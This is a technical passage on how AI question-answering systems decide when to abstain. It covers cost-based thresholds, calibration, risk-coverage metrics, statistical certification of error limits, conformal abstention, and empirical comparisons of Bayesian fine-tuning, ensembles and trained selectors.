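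Daheim and colleagues also average the sampled settings' probabilities token by token as a reply is written, but this can produce answers that no setting would give. Suppose one setting always answers "New York" and another always answers "Los Angeles", but if a reply already began with "New", the second would continue with "Orleans" 80% of the time. Averaging whole answers gives New York and Los Angeles 0.5 each. Averaging token by token gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and then "Orleans" 0.4, so the system answers "New Orleans" one time in five. Token-by-token averaging also requires running all the settings at once. Pooling finished replies avoids both problems but requires more comparisons. With four settings and ten replies each, comparing all the replies with each other takes 1,600 comparisons, while comparing them only within each setting takes 400.

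Daheim and colleagues tested these scores for abstention on German-to-English translation, not question answering. With randomly sampled replies, the score from a single model worked well, and pooling several models improved it. With beam search, which keeps only the most probable strings, the single-model score failed completely, while pooling finished replies from several models worked much better. A system that already samples its replies at random may therefore gain only a little from also sampling the weights.

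## Setting the threshold for answering

An operator can calculate the threshold with simple algebra if they can assign a numerical penalty to a wrong answer and the system's confidence scores are calibrated probabilities. To set a limit on selective risk instead, they have to find the threshold by testing the system on labelled questions. The same labels can also support a statistical guarantee, but certifying a strict limit takes hundreds of them, and often thousands.

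### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it has an expected score of

$$p-c(1-p)=(1+c)\,p-c$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $c=1$, 0.9 for $c=9$ and 0.99 for $c=99$. The penalty of 2 in the Tartu and Lisbon example gives a threshold of two thirds.

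The rule is named after Chow, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) presents it as the way to minimise total expected loss when abstaining carries a fixed penalty. No other rule that uses the same probabilities can do better on average, because Chow's rule chooses the option with the lower expected loss on each question.

The penalty $c$ is the number of right answers that would make up for one wrong one, which helps in choosing its value. Someone who runs a trivia app might set $c$ to 1. An election office might decide that 99 correct deadlines don't make up for a wrong one that makes a voter miss the election, in which case the threshold has to be above 0.99.

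Abstaining may also do harm, for example to a person who has nobody else to ask. If it costs $a$ points, the system should answer when $(1+c)p-c>-a$, that is, when

$$p>\frac{c-a}{1+c}$$

With $c=9$ and $a=1$, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If the penalty for abstaining equals the penalty for a wrong answer, the system should always answer. But if "I don't know" sends the question to a librarian who often finds the answer, abstaining might be worth half a point. Then $a=-0.5$ and the threshold rises to 0.95.

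The penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that can hand control back to the driver. They prefer to let the user specify a tolerable error rate instead.

### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

Chow's rule compares $c/(1+c)$ with the probability that the answer is right, so the confidence score must equal that probability. Suppose $c=9$ and an overconfident model is right on 75% of the answers it scores at 0.90. The operator expects to break even on those answers but loses an average of 1.5 points per answer, since $0.75-9\times0.25=-1.5$. An underconfident score makes the system withhold good answers, as with the imaginary model C.

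One remedy is to calibrate the score before applying the rule, for example by temperature scaling. Another is to ignore the score's scale and choose the threshold by trying candidates on labelled questions. Only the second makes sense for a score that was not designed as a probability, such as the mean minus one standard deviation. Wieczorek and colleagues chose the thresholds for that score that maximised points on a validation set.

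With a threshold of 0.9, the least certain answers that a perfectly calibrated system accepts have a 10% chance of being wrong, and all the others are safer. The expected error rate is therefore usually below 10%, though people easily misread the threshold as meaning that 10% of the answers will be wrong. If the system accepts 100 answers, 60 of them at 0.99 confidence, 30 at 0.95 and 10 at 0.90, the expected number of errors is 0.6 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.1, or about 3%.

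An operator who wants "at most 10% wrong" could therefore lower the threshold considerably. Adding 30 answers, each with a 0.75 probability of being correct, would bring the error rate to about 8%, still within the limit. At a penalty of 9, however, those answers would reduce the expected total from 69 to 24. A limit on the average error rate allows low error rates on easy questions to offset high ones on hard questions, so it is a poor substitute for a penalty when the operator knows how harmful an error is.

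### Measuring the trade-off

The table compares possible thresholds using ten imaginary answers ranked by confidence. Each row gives the results of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so the system answers that question and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Effective reliability, $c=1$ | Effective reliability, $c=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
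| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 20.0% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.85 | right | 60% | 16.7% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14.3% | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 22.2% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% | 0.4 | −2.0 |

**The risk-coverage curve** plots selective risk against coverage, here the fourth column against the third. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trace it to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper. The area under the curve sums it up in one number, which with $N$ questions is the average selective risk over all the rows:

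$$\text{area}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}r_k$$

For this table the area is 0.128, and lower is better. Ranking the answers at random would give an average of 0.30, the overall error rate. A perfect ranking, with all seven right answers on top, would still get 0.065 because the three wrong answers count once the system has to answer everything. The *excess* area is the difference between the actual and perfect areas, here 0.063, and is the part that a better confidence score could remove. The plain area also depends on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a smaller area even if its ranking is worse.

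**Coverage at risk** reads a single point off the curve:

$$C@R=\max_\gamma\,C(\gamma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(\gamma)\le R$$

Here $C(\gamma)$ and $r(\gamma)$ are the coverage and selective risk at threshold $\gamma$. In the table, coverage at 10% risk is 40%, and coverage at 15% risk is 70%. The risk is higher at some coverage levels below 70%, because selective risk can fall again as the system answers more questions.

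Coverage at 10% risk depends heavily on confident errors. If the wrong answer at 0.90 had been right, coverage would have been 70%. If it had instead swapped places with the right answer at 0.99, no threshold would have brought the risk below 14.3%, so coverage would have been zero. The same swap would have lowered ROC AUC from 0.81 to 0.62, which still looks like a useful score. For a system that may make very few errors, coverage at a given risk is the less misleading measure, because it shows when there are wrong answers at the very top of the ranking.

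The same sensitivity makes it noisy. Wieczorek and colleagues found their results stable only down to a limit of about 0.5%, because below that a few overconfident answers or mislabelled questions decide the outcome.

**Effective reliability** is the average number of points per question under Chow's scoring:

$$\Phi_c=\frac{1}{N}\big(\text{right answers given}-c\times\text{wrong answers given}\big)$$

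Abstentions score zero, so a system with a negative score does worse than one that never answers. At $c=1$, the best rows in the table score 0.5. At $c=9$, Chow's threshold of 0.9 is just low enough to include the wrong answer with confidence 0.90, and the score is −0.5. A threshold of 0.92 would have given 0.4.

Choosing the threshold of 0.92 after seeing the answers is unfair. Coverage at risk has this flaw, because the threshold is chosen on the same questions used to compute the score. Wieczorek and colleagues defend the practice for comparing methods. If the threshold came from other data, two systems would differ both in coverage and in how closely they kept to the risk limit, which would make them hard to rank. For effective reliability, they choose the threshold on validation data and report the score on test data. A team deploying a system should trust only results obtained this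 way, since it won't have the answers to future questions when it sets the threshold.

### An upper limit on the error rate

A separate validation set removes the cheating but not the luck. Five errors among 500 accepted answers is an observed selective risk of 1%, but a system with a true rate of 1.8% would produce five or fewer fairly often. To promise something about future questions, one needs an upper confidence limit. The usual recipe is this:

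1. Set aside labelled questions that played no part in training the model, choosing the prompt or fitting the confidence score. Statisticians call this the calibration set, though it has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities.
2. Write down the candidate thresholds.
3. Run the system and mark each answer right or wrong. For each threshold, count the accepted answers, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$.
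4. Compute an upper confidence limit on the true selective risk.
5. Keep the loosest threshold whose limit is below the target.

The standard limit for step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom mj\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $m$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. With $\delta=0.05$, if the true rate were above the solution, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than one in twenty. Five errors in 500 answers is an observed rate of 1%, but it only supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 2.1%.

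Certifying an error rate below 1% takes the fewest accepted answers when none of them is wrong. The sum then has a single term, $(1-b)^m$, and $0.99^m$ first drops below 0.05 at $m=299$. Each error raises the number of accepted answers required, to about 1,050 with five errors.

| Target for selective risk | Accepted answers needed, no errors, one threshold | The same, 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction |
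|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 2% | 149 | 297 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,196 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

These counts are of accepted answers, so a system that answers 40% of questions needs about 750 labelled questions to produce 299. They are also minimums. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error, so a team that collects only the minimum will probably fail to certify it. With about 1,050 accepted answers and up to five errors allowed, the same system's chance of passing is a little better than even.

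Some methods replace the Clopper–Pearson limit with Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simple closed form:

$$\frac km+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Hoeffding's bound is valid but much looser than the exact one at low error rates. For five errors in 500 answers, it gives an upper limit of 6.5%, and certifying an error rate of at most 1% would take almost 15,000 accepted answers, even if none were wrong. Computers can solve the exact equation instantly, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's bound when answers are marked simply right or wrong.

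### The price of trying several thresholds

Each test in step 4 has a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is just over the target. If we try 20 thresholds and keep the loosest that passes, the chance of keeping one that misses the target can exceed 5%. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat this as a multiple-testing problem, and two of their solutions are relevant here.

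The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which is where the 597 in the table comes from. The correction is safe but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, so chance tends to push their measured error rates in the same direction.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, normally from strictest to loosest, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can only go wrong if it passes the first threshold in the order whose true risk is over the target, because otherwise it stops there or earlier. The probability of passing that threshold is at most $\delta$. This holds even if the true risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold loosens. *When Can Conformal Risk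 Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes the same point and scans 200 evenly spaced thresholds in this way. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 thresholds, certifying a 1% risk would take at least 826 error-free answers instead of 299.

The method's weakness is that it can stop too early. In the table of ten answers, a single error at 0.90 interrupts a run of good results, and a scan that met such a stretch would stop before reaching the better thresholds beyond it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the scan to start from several points, with $\delta$ divided among them.

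*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compared the Bonferroni correction with fixed-sequence testing by repeating a calibration 300 times with different draws of data. At the paper's main target, the Bonferroni correction never certified an answering policy, while two testing orders fixed in advance certified one in 23 and 22 runs. At a target of 0.5%, no policy passed under any order. Fixed-sequence testing is clearly better, but it can't make up for too few labels.

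Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure sorts the labelled answers by confidence and tests the threshold that accepts the top half. If the upper limit on the error rate is below the target, it tries a looser threshold, and if not, a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 labelled examples this takes 13 tests, so each runs at $\delta/13$ instead of the $\delta/5000$ needed to test every threshold. The proof treats each tested threshold as fixed in advance, but the search chooses it using the same labels, so a list of thresholds written beforehand is better justified.

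In practice the procedure met its error targets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a 1% target and $\delta=0.001$, it answered for 79% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Results on the harder CIFAR-100 set show why the upper limit is necessary. With a 2% target, the accepted images in the calibration half had an error rate of only 1.19%, and the upper limit was 1.97%. The error rate in the test half was 1.87%, which was within the limit but more than 50% higher than the rate an operator would have promised based on the calibration images alone.

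We can also avoid this problem by choosing the threshold first, by Chow's rule or on a separate validation set, and then testing only that one, because a single test needs no correction. But using some labelled questions to choose the threshold leaves fewer to certify it.

### Two methods for language models

Two papers from 2026 apply the recipe to question answering. Both use uncertainty scores, where lower is better, and call selective risk the false discovery rate.

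*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate and picks the loosest threshold that passes along with every stricter one. This is fixed-sequence testing, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. Taken literally, the rule could never accept anything, because the scan ends at the first failure and the strictest thresholds always fail. A threshold that lets through only one answer has an upper limit of at least 95%, however good the model. The scan therefore has to start at a threshold where the system already accepts a few dozen answers, and the operator has to choose that starting point without looking at which answers were right.

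Researchers tested COIN on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set of everyday reasoning questions, and on TriviaQA, splitting the data in half 100 times. They compared it with conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate predictor of correctness and compares each new question with the whole calibration set. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on CommonsenseQA and an error limit of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the model's right answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. At a limit of 19%, it kept all of them.

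This result is less impressive than it looks because the model was wrong on only about 16.5% of the questions before any filtering. An error limit of 15% therefore required little filtering, and a limit of 19% required none. The newer method still did better than conformal alignment, which discarded about half the right answers at the same limit.

With the Vicuna 13B model and a target error rate of 25%, the Hoeffding version of COIN kept 92% of the right answers and the Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%. This seems impossible, because Hoeffding's bound is never the tighter of the two and so shouldn't keep more answers. The scoring probably explains the result. Wang and colleagues count a trial as zero whenever the error rate on the test half exceeds the target. The tighter bound puts the system closer to the target, so random variation takes it over more often. Figures without that rule would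 be a better guide to how many questions get an answer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a very similar method, CIC, which uses semantic entropy from ten replies as its main score. The table gives its results on TriviaQA with the Clopper–Pearson limit, again from 100 random splits. The shares and error rates are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

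| Model | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered at 5% limit | Errors among those | Splits with no threshold | Answered at 10% limit | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 | 52% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 | 83% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 | almost all | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 | 94% | 9.0% |
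| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 67% | 3.9% | 0 | 93% | 9.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 | 57% | 8.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 57% | 3.7% | 0 | 89% | 9.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B makes more errors overall than the largest Qwen model, but it can answer more questions at a 5% error limit because its semantic entropy ranks the answers better. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold met the 5% limit in any split for six of the seven models.

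The error rate in the Vicuna 7B row is 5.7%, above the 5% limit. This doesn't break the guarantee, which allows for failure in a small share of all splits and counts "no threshold found" as a success. Only one split in 100 produced a threshold, probably because the model did unusually well on that split's calibration half by chance. On CommonsenseQA, Vicuna 13B averaged 5.5% error in the 14 splits that produced a threshold. If a system can barely reach its target, an operator has reason to be suspicious of a certificate for that target and to test again on fresh questions.

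CIC has a more serious problem. The proof covers a fixed list of $K$ thresholds, each tested at $\delta/K$ (the Bonferroni correction). The experiments test at the full $\delta$, which Dong and Shinnou justify as fixed-sequence testing. But the printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold, continues after failures, and keeps the last one that passes. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure, and fixed-sequence testing would stop at the first failure. If 20 thresholds were all slightly over the target and their results were independent, at least one would pass by luck 64% of the time. The results for real thresholds are so strongly correlated that the true figure must be far lower, and the average error rates in the table are mostly acceptable. Still, anyone who implements CIC should either stop at the first failure or apply the Bonferroni correction.

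The two papers also define "power" differently. In COIN, it is the share of correct answers that the system gives rather than withholds. In CIC, it is coverage, the share of all questions that the system answers.

### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It usually returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes how to use this for abstention, by having the system decline to answer whenever the set is too large to be useful. In this literature, "coverage" means the probability that the set contains the right answer, not the share of questions answered.

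Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply the idea to a single answer. Their system samples several replies to the same question, uses their agreement as the confidence score, and abstains when agreement is too low. To set the threshold, they use conformal risk control, which for answers marked right or wrong comes down to a simple count. With $n$ labelled questions, take the loosest threshold $\gamma$ at which the number of wrong answers given, $k(\gamma)$, satisfies

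$$\frac{k(\gamma)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 labelled questions and $\alpha=0.1$, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. The 1 added to the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the next question.

This requires far less data than the recipe above. For a target of 1%, 99 questions without a wrong answer are enough, compared with 299 accepted answers for the recipe. But the guarantee is weaker in two ways.

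The limit $\alpha$ applies to the share of wrong answers among *all* questions, including those the system declined. Suppose that, with $\alpha=0.1$, a system answers 7% of all questions wrongly, which is within the limit. If it abstains on 65%, it answers only 350 of every 1,000 questions and gets 70 of them wrong, so 20% of the answers users see are false. Someone who thought "at most 10% hallucinations" described the answers users see would be misled.

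This quantity is used because conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. In the table of ten, the number of wrong answers given goes 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 from the bottom row up. Selective risk can rise because the number of answers in its denominator also shrinks.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. If many teams followed the procedure, each with its own labelled questions, their average rate would be within $\alpha$, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many teams would exceed it. With the Clopper–Pearson method, each team has a 95% chance of being under $\alpha$.

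Conformal abstention makes sense when the operator has few labels and cares about the total number of errors a service makes in a day. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the selective risk, and I would not accept the conformal number as a substitute.

### What the guarantee covers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, write the promise of selective accuracy as

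$$P\big(\text{answer is right}\mid\text{confidence}\ge\hat\gamma\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the chosen threshold. It is a statement about an average, over all the questions that clear the threshold and that resemble the held-out ones. It lapses when the questions change. It lapses too if the operator changes the model, the prompt or the sampling temperature, because the labels then describe a system that is no longer running.

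The meaning of an error limit also depends on how answers are marked. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as right if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher, while Wang and colleagues require 0.7. Under the looser rule, Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on 8.8% of questions. In the COIN experiments, the same model still had an error rate of 19% among accepted answers at a limit of 23%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but lenient marking counts near misses as correct, and these can include a wrong date that looks very similar to the right one.

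Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent evidence. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* had an average of 4.74 answers per problem and found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. By a standard formula from survey sampling, 299 such answers carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. Keeping one answer per question removes this correlation. A team that samples ten replies to each question to compute semantic entropy still has only one trial per question.

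No certificate applies to a single answer. A medical information service with a certified selective risk of 1% could have an error rate of 0.5% on 95% of the accepted questions and 10.5% on the remaining 5%. If that 5% consists of questions about doses for children, the average hides the errors that matter most. To certify 1% for those questions alone, the service needs at least 299 accepted answers about children's doses, all of them correct.

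## Tests of Bayesian abstention against simpler methods

In most published tests, a model that averages over a posterior can answer more questions within a strict error limit than one that uses a single set of weights. The gain in coverage ranges from barely visible to more than 15 percentage points. Simpler methods achieve much of this gain, and in some tests they do better. The two strongest are an average of three ordinary models and a trained selector, which is a small add-on that scores each answer.

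### A Laplace head on BERT

Di Sipio ran three experiments, each closer to real question answering than the one before. In the first, a small network with a sampled posterior classified 150 iris flowers into three species from four measurements. For some flowers, the two most likely species had similar probabilities with wide error bars, and a cautious system would abstain in these cases. Di Sipio concludes that the posterior reduced overconfidence, but does not describe an ordinary network trained on the same flowers, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

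The second experiment was the 30-question test with a sampled head on DistilBERT. The questions were easy, such as the capital of France or the sum of 2 and 2. Accuracy rose as the system declined its least confident answers, so the confidence scores were informative, but they were too high overall. The confident error described earlier came from this test, but one case in 30 questions is little evidence of how common such errors are. The answer key also has at least one mistake. It gives Kyoto as the capital of Japan, so a model that confidently chose Tokyo would have counted as confidently wrong.

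In the third experiment, Di Sipio fine-tuned BERT on CommonsenseQA with LoRA adapters in the last two layers, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the answer head. Each question included the correct answer and two of its four wrong options, picked at random, so random guessing would be right a third of the time instead of a fifth. As the system abstained more, the Laplace version stayed slightly more accurate than the point estimate. Calibration hardly changed because both versions were already close to ideal.

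Di Sipio calls the effect modest and reports no repeated runs, so a difference this small could be chance. The set-up also limited how much the posterior could contribute, because the adapters were point estimates and the sampled heads could differ only in how they weighted the same features from the layers below.

### Visual questions at a 1% error limit

Wieczorek and colleagues ran a larger test with clearer results. They used the variational optimiser IVON to fine-tune three models that answer questions about images, ViLT and two sizes of BEiT-3. For comparison, they trained the same models with AdamW, a version of the usual Adam optimiser, and they averaged every result over three training runs. They used two data sets. In VQAv2, the models answer questions about single photographs by choosing from 3,129 possible answers. In NLVR2, they judge whether a statement about two photographs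 is true.

The table gives results for BEiT-3 large. "Rescaled" means temperature scaling on NLVR2 and vector scaling on VQAv2. Vector scaling fits separate corrections for the different answers.

| Method | Passes per question | VQAv2: coverage at 1% risk | VQAv2: calibration error | NLVR2: coverage at 1% risk | NLVR2: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 32.2% | 0.039 | 41.1% | 0.041 |
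| Ordinary training, rescaled | 1 | 34.5% | 0.016 | 41.1% | 0.012 |
| Dropout at test time | 64 | 34.5% | 0.018 | 44.7% | 0.017 |
| Three ordinary models, averaged | 3 | 37.0% | 0.020 | 53.2% | 0.009 |
| Ordinary model with trained selector | 1, plus the selector | 39.5% | 0.011 | not reported | not reported |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 35.4% | 0.035 | 31.1% | 0.062 |
| Variational, 64 samples | 64 | 37.1% | 0.018 | 49.2% | 0.029 |
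| Three variational models, averaged | 192 | 38.0% | 0.015 | 52.2% | 0.023 |

Variational training with 64 samples raised coverage on VQAv2 from 32.2% to 37.1% and cut the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.018. Accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 78.9%, so nearly all of the coverage gain came from better confidence scores. The gain was largest under strict error limits; with a 5% error rate allowed, coverage rose only from 63.2% to 64.7%.

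A perfect ranking of the same answers would allow coverage of about 79% at a 1% limit, more than twice the variational model's coverage.

These figures are also slightly optimistic for every method, because coverage at risk is calculated with a threshold chosen on the test questions themselves. When Wieczorek and colleagues instead chose the threshold on validation questions, aiming for a 1% error rate, BEiT-3 large had an error rate of 1.20% on the VQAv2 test set after variational training and 1.23% after ordinary training. Both slightly exceed the target, which is why the previous section uses upper confidence limits.

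Wieczorek and colleagues also found that, during fine-tuning, coverage at strict limits starts to fall before accuracy does. A team that keeps the version with the best accuracy or the lowest validation loss therefore often keeps one that has already become worse at abstaining. For both kinds of training, the researchers chose the stopping point by average coverage at limits from 1% to 5%, which requires no Bayesian method.

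### Where the gain comes from

The variational system differs from the ordinary one in its training, its averaging over samples and its penalty for disagreement between samples. On VQAv2, most of the gain came from the training. BEiT-3 large went from 32.2% to 35.4% with the mean weights alone, which need one pass per question. Averaging 64 samples added 0.6 points, and penalizing disagreement by subtracting one standard deviation added another 1.1.

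On NLVR2 the same steps gave 41.1%, 31.1%, 48.2% and 49.2%. The one-pass variant, which uses the mean weights, lost ten points of coverage and was worse calibrated than the ordinary model, and only sampling reversed the loss. With BEiT-3 base, the one-pass variant gained four points at a 1% limit and lost about one at 0.5%. Wieczorek and colleagues don't explain the reversal. NLVR2 is small enough that a few confident errors can change these figures a lot, but a team that plans to use the one-pass variant to save computation should still test it on its own questions.

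The penalty for disagreement helped most when the error limit was strictest. At a limit of 0.5% on NLVR2, it raised coverage from 10.6% to 15.4% for BEiT-3 base and from 27.6% to 32.9% for BEiT-3 large. At 5%, no method was clearly better. The penalty requires almost no extra computation once the samples exist, so there is little reason to leave it out of a system with a strict limit.

Chen found larger gains with the same optimiser on questions about sound recordings. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 3 billion weights, using a LoRA adapter. The multiple-choice questions came from three sets, which covered marine mammal calls, the order and timing of sounds in ten-second clips, and complex everyday scenes. The table shows results for the three sets combined, averaged over ten training runs.

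| | AdamW | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 3.8% | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| Coverage at 5% risk | 41.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 73.8% | 76.6% | 77.3% |

Here too, most of the improvement came from the mean weights, about 13 of the 16 points at a 1% limit. With four samples or fewer, sampling could give lower accuracy and coverage than a single pass with the mean weights.

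The 1% figures rest on few questions. On the everyday scenes, the ordinary model's coverage was 1.4% of about 1,600 questions, or some 22 answers. With fewer than 100 answers, a single error breaks a 1% limit, so the ordinary models must usually have had a wrong answer among their few dozen most confident ones. That is a real weakness, but one or two questions can decide how large it looks. The gain at 5% is steadier evidence, and it is just as large. (Chen's discussion at one point describes coverage at 1% risk as the result of abstaining on 1% of questions. The paper's own definition is the usual one, and the numbers fit it.)

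Chen compared IVON only with AdamW, without weight decay or dropout, and did not test temperature scaling, an ensemble or a trained selector. The study therefore shows that variational training beats a plain baseline by a wide margin, but not whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Ensembles and trained selectors

The visual study did include such remedies. Averaging three ordinary copies of BEiT-3 large gave 37.0% coverage on VQAv2, indistinguishable from the variational model's 37.1%. On NLVR2, the same ensemble reached 53.2%, four points more than the variational model. Averaging three variational models gave 52.2% on NLVR2, so the posterior did not improve the ensemble there.

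The ensemble needs three forward passes for each question, and the variational model needs 64. Wieczorek and colleagues object that an ensemble multiplies the work of training, but training happens only once, so a busy service could quickly save more computation than the extra training used.

The ensemble did worse than the variational version in other tests. With ViLT, the least accurate of the three models, its coverage on VQAv2 at a 1% limit was 12.3%, compared with 19.7%. With BEiT-3 large at a 0.5% limit, it was slightly behind, at 26.5% compared with 28.1%.

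The trained selector gave the best result on VQAv2 at a 1% limit, raising coverage to 39.5% with an ordinary BEiT-3 large. With BEiT-3 base it reached 26.5%, compared with 24.7% for the variational model. Wieczorek and colleagues stress that the selector needs a further round of training designed for the task, and describe their own method as competitive without one. Part of the difference may come from accuracy, which was about half a point higher in the selector's runs. Even so, a team that has spare labelled questions and wants one fast pass per question has good reason to try a selector first. However, a selector learns from the errors in its training questions, and these figures don't show how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

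Evidence on text questions is thinner. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes keeping an explicit set of predictors in place of a posterior, and compares methods by their accuracy on the 80% of questions where they are most confident. In one comparison across five data sets, the proposed method came first on four, and an ensemble of LoRA adapters came first on the fifth, TriviaQA with the relevant passage supplied. Neither Laplace-LoRA nor Bayesian-LoRA came first on any. People who propose a method tend to tune it more carefully than its rivals, so the proposed method's four wins deserve less weight than the order of the other methods. Abstaining on a fixed fifth of the questions is also a much milder test than a 1% error limit. On TriviaQA without the passage, the winning method still got 13.5% of its accepted answers wrong.

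### When the questions get harder

Wieczorek and colleagues also mixed VQAv2 with AdVQA, a set of harder questions about photographs from the same collection. The models had been trained only on VQAv2.

| Share of harder questions | Coverage at 1% risk, ordinary | Coverage at 1% risk, variational |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 30.2% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
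| 67% | 2.6% | 6.5% |

The gap between the two columns stays at four to five points throughout, while coverage falls sharply. The relative advantage of variational training therefore grows, from about one sixth more answers to two and a half times as many. Wieczorek and colleagues take this to suggest that variational training may be fundamentally more robust. An operator could as reasonably conclude that both systems become nearly useless, since declining 93% of questions is not much better than declining 97%.

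Coverage also varied by question type, which the averages don't show. When a third of the questions in the mix were harder, the variational model's coverage of questions with numerical answers fell from 13.2% to 1.1%, and the ordinary model answered none of them. Most of the questions the systems still answered were yes-or-no questions.

The test also assumes that someone has labelled questions from the new mix and reset the threshold to keep errors at 1%. An operator who doesn't notice that the mix has changed will keep the old threshold and will probably get more errors instead of more abstentions.

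### Calibration with little training data

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues report less favourable results. They tested eight ways of fine-tuning an adapter, along with temperature scaling, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and averaged the results over four training runs. They argue that the test questions in earlier work were too easy to show differences between methods. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. When the model can already answer the questions, they argue, a Bayesian adapter is little more than a compute-intensive way to correct the model's probabilities.

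Temperature scaling makes that correction with one number. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it cut the 8-billion-weight model's calibration error from 0.056 to 0.033. BLoB reached the same value with ten passes per question, and ScalaBL did slightly better at 0.026. An ensemble of ten adapters was no better than a single adapter.

Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options each, comes with training sets of several sizes, so results on it show the effect of more training data. The figures are calibration errors for the model with 8 billion weights.

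| Training questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of 10 | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.252 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| 640 | 0.227 | 0.126 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| 2,558 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.041 |
| 10,234 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

BLoB's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrinks from 0.138 with 160 questions to 0.018 with 10,234, as one would expect of a posterior that narrows with more data.

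Temperature scaling used more labelled data in this comparison than a real team might have. Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, almost 200 times the size of the smallest training set. Fitting a single number takes far fewer, but a team with only 160 labelled questions would have to hold some back from training. BLoB performed slightly better and needed no validation labels.

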